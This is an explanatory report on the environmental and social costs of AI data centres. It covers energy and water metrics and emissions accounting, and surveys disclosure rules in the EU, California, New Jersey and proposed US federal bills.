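# Making AI pay its social and environmental costs: the triple bottom line, reporting duties and charges

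## The triple bottom line and the costs AI leaves to others

The triple bottom line is the idea that people should judge an organisation on its social and environmental results as well as its profit. The name comes from bookkeeping. A company's income statement lists what it earned and spent that year, and the last line, the bottom line, gives the profit or loss. The statement leaves out the company's effects on its neighbours or on a river unless someone billed the company for them.

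John Elkington, a British business writer who founded the consultancy SustainAbility, coined the phrase "triple bottom line" in 1994 and made the full argument for it in his 1997 book *Cannibals with Forks*. According to SourceWatch's *Triple bottom line*, he wanted companies to prepare three separate accounts: the usual one for profit, a "people account" of how responsibly they had treated people, and a "planet" account of how they had treated the environment. Elkington said that business thinking overlooked the social and wider economic sides of creating value, and that he was looking for language business people would accept. A few companies took him almost literally, such as the Danish company Novo, which supplemented its 2019 financial statements with a social statement and an environmental one. Many others used the idea to justify trading one result against another, and in 2018 Elkington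 proposed a "recall" of his own phrase, as Goldstein describes in *The Triple Bottom Line*.

Economists have long called much of what the ordinary bottom line leaves out "externalities". An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the transaction causing it. Suppose a household buys firewood for its stove, and the family next door breathes the smoke. Neither the buyer nor the seller had any reason to count the harm to the neighbours, so the price of the wood does not include it, and the household burns more than it would if it had to pay for that harm.

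A data centre, the building full of computers on which AI runs, can leave costs to the town that supplies its water. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) warns that many American communities lack the public water capacity to meet data centres' peak demand for cooling, especially on the hottest days of the year. If a town enlarges its pipes and spreads the cost over every water bill, households help pay for capacity they may never use. AI can also have external benefits. When a firm uses it to save energy, the firm keeps the money it saves, and other people benefit from the cleaner air. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if companies overcome the barriers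 to adopting them.

### Effects on the world and risks to investors

The triple bottom line concerns what a company does to the world, whereas ESG (environmental, social and governance) developed as an investor's view of risk, meaning the chance that a drought, a strike or a bribery case will cost shareholders money. Companies use the ESG headings to report non-financial matters, mainly to investors. A company can look good on ESG measures and still do a fair amount of damage, provided the damage is unlikely to cost its shareholders money. The two ideas are easy to confuse, and they share some history. *Triple bottom line*, a glossary entry by the asset manager Robeco, calls Elkington's idea an early framework for sustainable investing.

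Reporting rules turn this difference into a test, which accountants call materiality. Under financial materiality, a company must report any matter that could affect its finances. Double materiality also requires it to report matters through which it affects people or nature.

A data centre might buy water at a low fixed price from a town whose reservoir is falling. The water bill is tiny compared with the cost of the computers, so a company that applies only the financial test could reasonably leave the town's water out of its report. Under double materiality, a serious effect on the town is enough to require reporting. The two tests differ less when the town has some power over the company. The IEA reports that communities are opposing data centre projects, and a refused building permit matters under the financial test too.

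### From the chip to the user

Several companies stand between a power station and a person typing a question to a chatbot, and each records only part of the cost in its accounts. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website is one of these companies.

The chain begins with a chip maker, whose suppliers mine and refine the materials and whose factories use a lot of electricity and very pure water. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites a 2021 review that attributed about 30% of emissions from information and communication technology to extracting materials and to manufacturing and transporting equipment, and 70% to using it. Those figures include phones and home computers, so they are only a rough guide to AI. The share from use is probably higher for data centre servers, which are used far more heavily than laptops.

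A data centre operator then installs the chips and buys electricity to run them and, often, water to cool them. AI equipment uses an unusual amount of power for its size. According to the IEA, by 2027 a single rack of servers the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak power demand of 65 households. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the operator has to remove.

The model provider, which develops the model and puts it on the market, rents or owns this computing capacity. The bank is the deployer because it uses the model in its own work, and its customer is the user. One company may fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres and develops the Gemini models. Social costs can arise anywhere along the chain, from poor working conditions in a mine to bank software that wrongly rejects a loan applicant.

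Providers use data centres for training, which is building a model from data, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests. Both need electricity for servers and cooling. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) concludes that inference probably takes the larger share. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training Grok 4, a fairly large model, took about 0.31 terawatt-hours (TWh; one is a billion kilowatt-hours). AI-focused data centres used about 155 TWh in 2025, so training that model came to 0.2% of the total, and 250 efforts of that size would account for half. The evidence is thin, because companies rarely publish how much electricity they use for training, let alone for experiments that never become products. If inference does take the larger share, rules that cover only training would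 miss most of the electricity, and the choices of deployers such as the bank matter a good deal.

AI uses water at the chip factory, at the data centre, and at the power stations that supply the data centre, many of which use water for steam and cooling. Operators can save water on site by cooling with air alone, but *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* points out that this is less efficient, so it raises electricity demand when summer heat is already straining the grid.

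### The standard measures

Almost every proposal to regulate data centres uses two ratios. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computers, so the ideal is 1.0. A site that draws 120 megawatt-hours (MWh) from the grid to deliver 100 MWh to its computers has a PUE of 120 ÷ 100 = 1.2. The other 20 MWh goes to cooling and lighting or is lost in the power equipment. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water a data centre uses per kilowatt-hour (kWh) that reaches its computers. If the same site uses 150,000 litres while delivering those 100 MWh, or 100,000 kWh, its WUE is 150,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1.5 litres per kWh.

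Neither ratio measures an operator's total use of energy or water, or whether its computers did anything useful with the energy. An operator could double its computing and its burden on the local grid and still have a PUE of 1.2. Dry cooling uses less water but more electricity, so an operator can improve its WUE by making its PUE worse. A regulator who looks at only one ratio may therefore reward a company for replacing one environmental burden with another.

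Companies sort greenhouse gas emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers a company's own emissions, Scope 2 covers those from producing the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers those of its suppliers and customers. For a data centre operator, Scope 1 includes emissions from its backup generators, Scope 2 includes those from the power stations that supply its electricity, and Scope 3 includes those from manufacturing its chips.

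The same tonne of carbon dioxide can appear in several companies' reports. When a gas-fired power station supplies the data centre behind a bank's chatbot, the same tonne counts under the power company's Scope 1, the data centre operator's Scope 2 and the bank's Scope 3. The overlap is deliberate, because all three have some influence over the emission, but it means that nobody can find AI's total emissions by adding up company reports. Emissions can also change scope without changing in quantity. An operator that burns gas in its own turbines reports the emissions under Scope 1, but if it bought gas-fired power from the grid, it would report them under Scope 2. The IEA expects that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas-fired generation may be supplying data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

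### How much electricity, and how much of it for AI

Data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, or about 1.5% of the world's electricity. Our World in Data compares this to Germany's annual generation. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the IEA projected roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 in its Stated Policies Scenario. This was slightly above the 950 TWh the agency had projected that April.

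Emissions will depend on where operators build. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the same November outlook projects natural gas will supply around 60% of American data centres' electricity by 2030 and coal nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China, while renewables will meet around 70% of the need in the European Union. Worldwide, emissions would rise by 70% even though the average unit of electricity would become about 15% cleaner, because electricity use would double.

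A world average also hides how concentrated the demand is in certain places. Our World in Data reports that data centres use more than 20% of the electricity in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia, compared with 5% in the United States as a whole. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) cites projections from the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, that the US share could reach 9% to 17% by 2030. A range that wide makes it hard for utilities to know how many power lines to build, and somebody will have to pay for any that turn out to be unnecessary.

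How much of this is AI? The published answers differ by a factor of about five, largely because they count different things:

- Uptime Intelligence, which analyses the data centre industry, projected about 38 TWh a year for generative AI alone by the end of 2025. That is 8% of the 2025 total.
- Accelerated servers, the machines with the specialised chips on which most AI runs, took about 15% of data centre electricity by an IEA estimate that *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) uses as a proxy. The same machines took 24% of the electricity that went to servers, so their share rises to 24% if one divides cooling and other overheads among servers in proportion.
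- VU Amsterdam gives 15–20% for AI applications in 2024, and a report described in eWeek's *AI Data Centers’ Environmental Footprint Goes Beyond Energy Use* about 20% for 2025.
- AI-focused data centres used 155 of the 485 TWh in 2025, or 32%, in the IEA figures that Our World in Data presents. This counts whole sites. It takes in any other work done there, and misses AI that runs in ordinary data centres.
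- The data scientist Alex de Vries-Gao estimated that AI systems could need up to 23 gigawatts in 2025. Running at that level all year they would use about 200 TWh, or 41%, which is better read as a ceiling.

AI seems to have used between a sixth and a third of data centres' electricity in 2025. Its share is growing quickly. Consumption at AI-focused sites rose 50% that year, against 17% for all data centres, and the IEA expects such sites to use about half of the total by 2030. The range is hard to narrow because operators' environmental reports do not separate AI from other computing, as de Vries-Gao explains in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, so outsiders have to approximate AI's part from figures for whole data centres. Even the IEA's total of 485 TWh for 2025 is open to dispute. The data firm S&P Global puts it at 788 TWh, and cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves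 out, explains only about two-thirds of the difference. AI's water use is even harder to estimate. De Vries-Gao's range for 2025, as reported by The Independent, is 312 billion to 767 billion litres.

### Five responses

People who accept that these costs are real still disagree about what to do. Some want compulsory reporting, so that regulators, customers and host towns at least know how much energy and water a company uses. Others want every organisation that deploys AI to account for its social and environmental results alongside its financial ones. Of the five proposals, this is the closest to what Elkington had in mind.

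Many economists would rather charge whoever causes the harm, through a tax or an electricity tariff that applies whether or not anyone reads a report. Where a grid or river has no spare capacity, a price may seem too slow or too uncertain, so some argue for limits, such as minimum efficiency standards or a ban on new data centres. Others would rely on general law. They argue that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whether it comes from a data centre or a steelworks, and that environmental, employment and consumer law already applies to companies that build or use AI.

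## The case for compulsory reporting, and the European rules

Supporters of compulsory reporting point out that people have to make decisions about AI without knowing how much electricity and water it uses, which they cannot measure from outside. A bank choosing between two chatbots cannot pick the one that needs less electricity if neither provider publishes a figure. Grid planners need to know how much electricity the data centres in their region already use, and residents near a proposed data centre may want to know how much water the last one used.

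The bank's choice of model could make a large difference to energy use. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) lists the energy that processors used to answer 1,000 requests with different models. Among models that generate text, the figure ranged from 19 watt-hours for Google's small Gemma 7B to 3,426 for Cohere's Command-R Plus, about 180 times as much. The comparison is not quite fair, because the larger model can do things the smaller one cannot, but a bank that only wants to answer questions about opening hours may not need those abilities. Anyone can download these models and test them, but if a provider keeps a model on its own servers, buyers have to rely on what the provider chooses to publish.

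Most providers publish very little about their models' energy use or emissions. Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. They counted disclosure as direct if the developer gave any figure for energy or emissions, even a rough estimate, and as indirect if it released enough information for outsiders to make an estimate. Up to 2018, no developer disclosed directly, and 17% of the models allowed an outside estimate. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models. After ChatGPT was released at the end of that year, developers turned more of their research into commercial products and told the public less about it. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models came with no usable information.

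Disclosure looks worse when measured by use. Luccioni and colleagues examined the 20 most used models in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. They found one model with direct disclosure and three with indirect disclosure. Models with no disclosure handled 84% of the text. The count excludes people who open ChatGPT in a browser, and including them would probably have raised that share.

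Mistral and Google have since published more, releasing life-cycle analyses in 2025. Le Goff (2025), in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI*, credits public pressure for these analyses but adds that very few companies are open about the full environmental impact of their products. Neither company has to repeat the exercise or use the other's method.

Companies can also choose the more flattering emissions figure. An operator that buys renewable energy certificates, which are tradable records that a generator somewhere produced clean power, can report much lower emissions than the power stations on its grid produced to supply it. Accountants call this market-based accounting. Luccioni and colleagues want AI companies to be required to use the location-based method, which counts the emissions of the local grid. They are equally critical of the popular claim that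 AI could cut the world's emissions by 5 to 10%. The claim comes from a Boston Consulting Group report, and the firm repeated it in another report that Google commissioned. Neither report shows how the firm extrapolated from its clients' projects to the whole world.

When companies don't publish their energy use, other people guess at it. In 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, said that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. He had no connection with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A researcher took the energy use per search that Google had published in 2009, multiplied it by ten, and got about 3 watt-hours per exchange. Luccioni and colleagues checked 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 repeated either that number or the tenfold comparison. They point out that inflated estimates also hurt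 AI developers, and think this makes the developers even more secretive.

Companies usually reply that detailed figures would help their competitors. This objection has some merit, because a rival who knew how much energy a training run used could estimate how much computing went into it. Luccioni and colleagues answer that food companies list their ingredients and still compete.

### What data centre operators must report

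The European Union has made some of this reporting compulsory, starting with data centres. Article 12 of its Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires member states to make the owners and operators of data centres publish information about their energy performance. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. It applies to any data centre whose servers, storage and network equipment have a combined power demand of at least 500 kilowatts (kW), a tiny fraction of a large AI site's demand. Operators had to send their first reports to a European database by 15 September 2024 and their second by 15 May 2025, and they now report every year. Each report covers one site for the previous calendar year.

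EUDCA, the trade association for European data centre operators, sorts the required data into four groups: basic facts about the site, its energy and sustainability, its computing equipment and its data traffic. Operators report the total energy a site used, the part that reached its computers, its water use, the waste heat it passed on to others and the renewable energy it consumed. The database uses these figures to calculate PUE, WUE, the energy reuse factor (the share of energy that others reuse as heat) and the renewable energy factor (the share from renewable sources).

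These reports do not separate AI from other computing. Many operators also rent space and power to companies that bring their own servers, and they may know little about those machines. The Commission therefore let such operators state, in the first two rounds, what share of the floor area their equipment data covered. A model provider that rents space in this way appears in the database only as part of the operator's totals.

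Many operators have not reported. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that only 36% of eligible data centres, around 770, had done so by April 2026, which implies that about 2,100 should have. The Commission considered only 80% of the data accurate and reliable. If the bad data is spread evenly, the Commission has usable figures for fewer than three in ten eligible sites. Mereu (2026), in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, gives 770 as the number of sites that must report and cites an unnamed Commission official who said that half of them did so in 2026. The two accounts conflict over whether 770 sites reported or had to report, and one of them may be wrong. In either case, about half the sites or more are missing, so the published totals are a poor guide to what European data centres use.

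### How site figures became confidential

The public can see only national and EU totals. Article 5(5) of the 2024 regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep all data they receive about individual data centres confidential. It also classes the data as commercially sensitive under the EU's rules on access to documents, which gives officials grounds to refuse requests for it.

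Schmidt and Joyner, of the journalism group Investigate Europe, traced where this clause came from. In its draft of December 2023, the Commission said only that it would publish the data in aggregated form. Early in 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, both proposed an identical new article making all data on individual sites confidential. The Commission included it almost word for word in its final text that March. A year later, a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to stress that they had to comply with it.

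Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that the clause could breach EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right of access to environmental information. They object mainly that the clause covers everything, and Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argues that officials should decide case by case which figures deserve protection. A site's server capacity may well be a business secret, but its annual water use seems less likely to be one, and the people who share its reservoir have a strong interest in knowing it. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of the Belgian Constitutional Court, called the clause a clear violation. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, could not recall a comparable case. These are expert opinions given to journalists, not a court ruling.

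The Commission says that confidentiality was always part of its proposal. The preamble to the regulation justifies it on the grounds that the directive exempts trade secrets from publication and provides for a database that is public "on an aggregated level". This reasoning supports publishing totals, but it is a weaker justification for withholding figures that are not trade secrets, especially as the same directive requires member states to make operators publish information about their own sites. Article 5(5) binds only public authorities, so it does not remove that duty from operators. In practice, according to Schmidt and Joyner, only broad national data has been published.

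People close to the matter told Schmidt and Joyner that Commission officials also fear operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. Reporting has been low so far even with secrecy, though it might have been lower without it. Because reporting is a legal duty, governments could penalise operators that fail to report.

In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). Microsoft told Investigate Europe that it supported greater transparency and was taking steps to be more open while protecting confidential business information. The Commission kept the clause largely intact. Agence Europe's *Sustainability of data centres* describes a July draft that would make labels for individual sites public and keep the other data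 that operators submit confidential.

### The A to G label

The Commission adopted that label on 21 September 2026. Like the label on a refrigerator, it uses grades from A to G, with one grade for energy and another for water. CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers* gives the limits for the best and worst grades in the adopted regulation. They match those in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), a draft from March that has the full scale:

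| Class | Energy: PUE | Water: WUE (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.15 or less | 0.1 or less |
| B | above 1.15, up to 1.25 | above 0.1, up to 0.2 |
| C | above 1.25, up to 1.35 | above 0.2, up to 0.4 |
| D | above 1.35, up to 1.5 | above 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| E | above 1.5, up to 1.7 | above 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| F | above 1.7, up to 1.9 | above 0.8, up to 1.0 |
| G | above 1.9 | above 1.0 |

The middle grades come from the March draft. *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a summary of the July draft by the law firm Linklaters, reports that the Commission had left the scales unchanged, so the middle grades are probably the same in the adopted text.

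A data centre with a PUE of 1.2 and a WUE of 1.5 would get a B for energy and a G for water. The water grade depends on fresh water, including water from rivers and wells. Linklaters notes that operators who previously counted only drinking water may get a worse grade. The calculation covers only water that enters the site, so it leaves out the water that power stations and chip factories use.

The database will generate the labels automatically from operators' reports. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027, and each is valid for a year. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had two months from adoption to object to the regulation. That period would have ended around 21 November 2026 unless one of them extended it, but it is unclear whether the regulation has completed this step.

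Residents will learn less from the label than buyers will. In the March draft, it shows a site's location, size category and grades, whether the site can help balance the grid, and whether it is ready to supply waste heat. It does not show how much electricity or water the site used, so a town could learn that its data centre has a B for water without learning how much water it took from the local reservoir.

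The label also shows where a site's energy comes from, and this part caused the most trouble. The March draft counted only renewable sources. In June, *EU tells Big Tech* (Stan, 2026) reported that a dispute over nuclear power had delayed the label. The July draft added a "low-emission energy factor", which counts nuclear power as well as renewables and shows the nuclear figures separately.

Operators can claim renewable energy that they generate on site or buy directly from a producer. They can also buy guarantees of origin, the European form of renewable energy certificate. Where detailed enough certificates existed, the March draft would have required operators to match them to their consumption every 15 minutes and buy them from the same electricity market zone. The certificates would also have had to come from plants no more than ten years old, with an exception for existing long-term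 contracts. Eurelectric, the electricity industry's European association, objected in *Delegated Regulation on a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) that such an age limit would discriminate against existing hydro, nuclear and wind plants that produce equally clean power.

The July draft dropped the time limits for the basic figure, let operators buy certificates from connected zones, and moved the stricter test to a separate line on the label for energy from new plants. Mereu objects that a site that runs on coal or gas at night can buy enough certificates over the year to look green. This is a fair criticism of the basic figure, but certificates cannot improve a site's letter grades, which depend only on PUE and WUE. A careful buyer could also check the line for new plants. The weakness will matter more if public buyers or lenders start to rely on the basic figure alone.

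### The industry's objections

On the day of adoption, Peters (2026) set out the objections of CCIA Europe, a trade body for technology companies, in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*. CCIA Europe mainly objects that the scheme applies the same limits in Finland and southern Spain. Cooling takes more energy in a hot climate, so a well-run Spanish site may get a worse grade than a mediocre Finnish one. Each label will come with an explanatory document that discusses climate, but CCIA Europe points out that the document will not change the grade.

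In *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), the European Commission responds that people should mainly compare sites in the same region. The March draft also put a measure of local heat on the label. Comparing sites within a region works well enough for a customer choosing between two data centres near Madrid. A company deciding between Spain and Finland might even prefer the unadjusted grade, because it would have to pay for the extra cooling energy if it built in Spain.

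CCIA Europe's point is stronger for water. A litre matters far more in a dry region than in a wet one, but the grade doesn't reflect this. The Commission again leaves the difference to the explanatory document. According to CircleID, Microsoft had asked for looser limits, with the best grade for anything below 0.3 litres per kWh and the worst only above 2.0. Under those limits, the site with a WUE of 1.5 would have avoided a G, but the grades would still not have accounted for local drought.

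The trade body also argues that the water grade will push operators away from cooling with water and towards methods that use more electricity and cause more emissions. The trade-off is real, but the label grades water and electricity use separately, so readers can see when an operator has improved one at the expense of the other. The label also doesn't ban any cooling method. Operators could still face considerable pressure, because Linklaters expects the label to influence lending and public procurement, and the Commission plans to propose binding minimum standards in 2027.

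Another industry group, the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, wants a single grade that takes everything into account, according to MSP Channel's *Beware unintended consequences*. The Commission may consider one when it reviews the scheme by the end of 2028. Whoever designs the grade would have to decide how many litres of water count the same as one kilowatt-hour of energy.

CCIA Europe's remaining complaint about the method is that the low-emission factor leaves out geothermal energy, clean hydrogen and power from batteries. This looks fairly easy to fix, because the July draft that Agence Europe obtained allows the 2028 review to add geothermal energy and batteries, among other sources. CCIA Europe also warns that the scheme could drive investment out of the EU, but gives no figures to support this.

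A more basic problem is that the label does not measure how efficiently the computers themselves run, as Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) pointed out about the March draft. Suppose a site uses 120 MWh, of which 100 reach its computers, giving it a PUE of 1.2 and an energy grade of B. Its operator installs better servers that do the same work with 50 MWh, and the energy for cooling and other overheads falls from 20 MWh to 15. The site's total use falls to 65 MWh, but its PUE rises to 65 ÷ 50 = 1.3 and its grade drops to C. The 2028 review may add indicators for computing equipment, which would help to correct this.

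### Energy records for AI models

The EU's AI Act comes closer than a building label to giving the bank the information it needs to choose a model. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation that includes the model's energy consumption. Under Annex XI, this means "known or estimated" consumption, as Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* notes. A provider that does not know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources it used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

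The bank will probably never see this documentation, because providers prepare it for regulators and do not have to publish it. The energy requirement also does not cover water. Le Goff adds that the Act's rules focus on developing a model and largely neglect inference, which probably uses most of the electricity. A provider trains a model once but uses more energy for inference with every customer it adds.

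The Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a form on which providers can record energy use, but it also contains an exemption for missing energy data. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained about the exemption to the EU Ombudsman in October 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). He argues that it contradicts the Act and makes the duty unenforceable. He seems to have a good case. A provider that rents its computers may have no meter reading, but it should know roughly how many chips it used and for how long, and the Act allows it to estimate its energy use from that. The Ombudsman can recommend that the Commission change the code but cannot order it to, so a decision in Lagodinsky's favour would not by itself remove the exemption.

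Providers also lack a common method for measuring energy use. The Commission has asked for technical standards on the energy efficiency of AI, but the Bundesnetzagentur's guide says that the standards bodies have not yet delivered them. Without these standards, one provider could include failed training runs and the energy for cooling while another counted only the chips in the final run, and both could report the result as the model's energy consumption.

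In 2026 the Commission consulted developers, deployers and equipment suppliers on how to measure AI's energy use and emissions during inference as well as training. Digital Watch reports that the answers will also help the Commission design a possible energy and emissions label for AI. Such a label could give the bank the comparison it needs, provided the Commission makes it compulsory and providers test their models on the same tasks.

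## Reporting laws and bills in the United States and other countries

The US Congress has passed no law requiring data centres to report their energy and water use, so reporting duties depend on the state. California and New Jersey adopted reporting laws in 2026, which differ most in what the public can see. New Jersey will publish energy and water figures for each site, while California will publish only energy totals and does not require anyone to publish the water figures.

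### California's three laws

In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made data centres disclose their water consumption when they sought a local business licence (Office of Assemblymember Diane Papan, *Governor Vetoes Papan Bill to Track Data Center Water Use*, 2025). He wrote that he was "reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements" without understanding the effect on businesses and consumers (Government Technology, *Newsom Faces New Data Center Test as Backlash Builds*). A separate energy-reporting bill stalled in the state Senate that year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

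Public opposition to data centres then grew, and Papan introduced two new water bills. Newsom signed both on 21 September 2026, along with an energy bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Under California's usual rule, all three take effect on 1 January 2027.

The energy law, AB 1577, applies to data centres with an electrical capacity of at least 10 megawatts (MW), whether or not they run AI. GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026), a legislative tracking page, reproduces the final text. At least once a year, operators must send the California Energy Commission monthly figures for total energy use, peak load, PUE and fuel burned on site. They must also report "cooling degree days", a measure of how hot the weather was, which would let the Commission allow for climate when it compares sites. CCIA Europe complained that the EU label's grades do not allow for climate.

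Bauer-Kahan's original bill went further than the final law. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), it would have applied from 500 kW, the EU's threshold, and required monthly reports. It also covered waste heat and water, which the final law leaves out. The final law sets no penalty for failing to report and no date for the first reports, so their timing depends on how quickly the Commission acts. The Commission must publish the information every year, but only as anonymised totals, much as the EU does.

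AB 2619 covers water use at data centres of any size. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2619* (2026), an operator must give its water supplier an estimate of its water use before it first applies for a business licence or permit. The estimate covers an average year, the busiest month and the busiest day. The figure for the busiest day is especially useful to a town sizing its pipes for peak demand. When the operator renews its licence, it must tell the city or county how much water it used in the previous calendar year, where the water came from and its type of cooling system. Operators make these statements under penalty of perjury, so lying would be a crime, but honestly giving an estimate that turned out too low would not.

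AB 2469 applies earlier, when a developer asks for permission to build a data centre or to expand one in a way that raises its peak water use. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2469* (2026) bars a city or county from approving the project until the developer has submitted its projected water use and an assessment of whether local supplies can meet it. From 2028 the developer will also need a plan for five levels of drought. The developer must also report what kinds of jobs the project needs, how long they will last, what they pay and how many of the workers live in the county. This requirement is the closest any of the three laws comes to Elkington's "people account", although it covers only the project's own workforce and relies on estimates.

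### New Jersey publishes figures for each site

New Jersey also needed more than one attempt to pass a reporting law. In October 2025 Phil Murphy, then governor, returned a bill that would have required quarterly reports (New Jersey Governor's Office, *Senate Bill No. 4293*, 2025). His successor, Mikie Sherrill, signed a milder version on 27 August 2026. "Data center companies often treat their usage statistics like a trade secret," she said at the signing (Nieto-Munoz, *New NJ law requires data centers to report water and energy use*, 2026).

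New Jersey's law applies to almost every data centre in the state, whatever its size. Operators must report every six months to the Board of Public Utilities, the state's utility regulator. According to the lawyers McKillop and McGowan (2026) in *New Jersey Enacts Water and Energy Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*, the reports must include total energy use, computing equipment's energy use, total and peak daily water use, water sources and backup power supplies. The Board has to publish each report within 30 days. Sites that had already operated for a year had until 27 November 2026 to file, so their first reports should be online by late December.

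Data centres that receive state financial incentives must also report their PUE, WUE and other efficiency measures, which the Board must keep confidential. Keeping the PUE and WUE secret achieves very little, because anyone can calculate them from a site's public report. For example, if a site reports that it used 210,000 MWh and that 175,000 MWh reached its computers, its PUE is 210,000 ÷ 175,000 = 1.2. Dividing the published water figure by the energy that reached the computers gives the WUE.

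Commentators disagree somewhat about how much the public will see. Nieto-Munoz reports that the state would release a summary and that the law limits wider access. One loosely worded sentence in the bill as introduced, New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 3379* (2026), helps to explain the disagreement, because it could be read as making everything confidential. McKillop and McGowan apply the confidentiality only to the efficiency measures, as does another law firm, Pashman Stein Walder Hayden. Their reading is more convincing, since a duty to publish each report would make little sense if the whole report were secret.

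The reporting duty lasts three years, after which the Board will decide whether to make it permanent.

### Bills in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026, which Representative Don Beyer and Senator Ed Markey introduced in June as H.R. 9183 and S. 4727. A 2024 version would have created a voluntary reporting system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The new bill would require operators of AI data centres above 50 MW to report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year.

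The Senate text of U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026) would require more than either state does. Operators would report on energy, water, local air and water pollution, electronic waste, noise and light. The EPA would publish the reports, except for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. If an operator were six months late, the agency could fine it based on the size of its sites and the length of the delay, but the bill gives no amounts. It also sets no deadline for the EPA to write the detailed reporting rules, so the first reports could be years away even if Congress passed the bill.

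Another pair of bills, S. 4213 and H.R. 9825, would require operators to report mainly to states. The House version, U.S. Congress' *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), also provides for reports to the EPA and the secretaries of energy and agriculture. Jones (2026), in *Data Center Legislation Targets Footprint*, gives a threshold of 25 MW and says operators would have to project their consumption five years ahead. That forecast could be more useful to a grid planner than last year's total. An amendment from the Office of Senator Durbin seems to contain the same duty and would let states charge operators fees to pay for collecting the data. Jones also describes S. 5640, which covers electricity use, pollutants discharged into water and effects on air quality.

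The Data Center Oversight Act, H.R. 10950, which Representative Eugene Vindman introduced on 29 October, has the heaviest penalty. Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, reports that companies could be fined up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports. They would have to disclose whether a site's owners signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials, whether union workers helped build the site, and whether it is within 1,000 feet of a home or school. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, would publish the results.

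In the table, a dash marks a point on which Jones gives no detail.

| Measure | Who reports | What | To whom | What the public sees | Penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1577 | Sites of 10 MW or more | Energy use, peak load, PUE, fuel; energy and noise estimates before a permit | Energy Commission; city or county | Anonymised energy totals | None in the act | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
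| California AB 2619 | Sites of any size | Expected water use, then actual yearly use | Water supplier; city or county | No duty to publish | Perjury for false statements | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 2469 | Developers building or expanding a site | Water supply, drought plan, workforce | City or county | No duty to publish | No permit | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| New Jersey S3379 | Almost all sites | Energy, water, backup power | Board of Public Utilities | Each site's report, without efficiency measures | None in the bill as introduced | Law; in force |
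| H.R. 9183, S. 4727 | AI sites above 50 MW | Full range of environmental effects | EPA | Reports, without confidential business information | Fine after six months; no amount given | Proposed |
| H.R. 9825, S. 4213 | Sites of 25 MW or more | Monthly water use, energy efficiency, five-year projections | States, or federal agencies | – | – | Proposed |
| S. 5640 | Sites of 50 MW or more | Electricity, water pollutants, air quality | – | – | – | Proposed |
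| H.R. 10950 | Data centre operators | Ownership, energy, water, costs passed to other customers | Energy Information Administration | Published information | Up to $1 million a day | Proposed |

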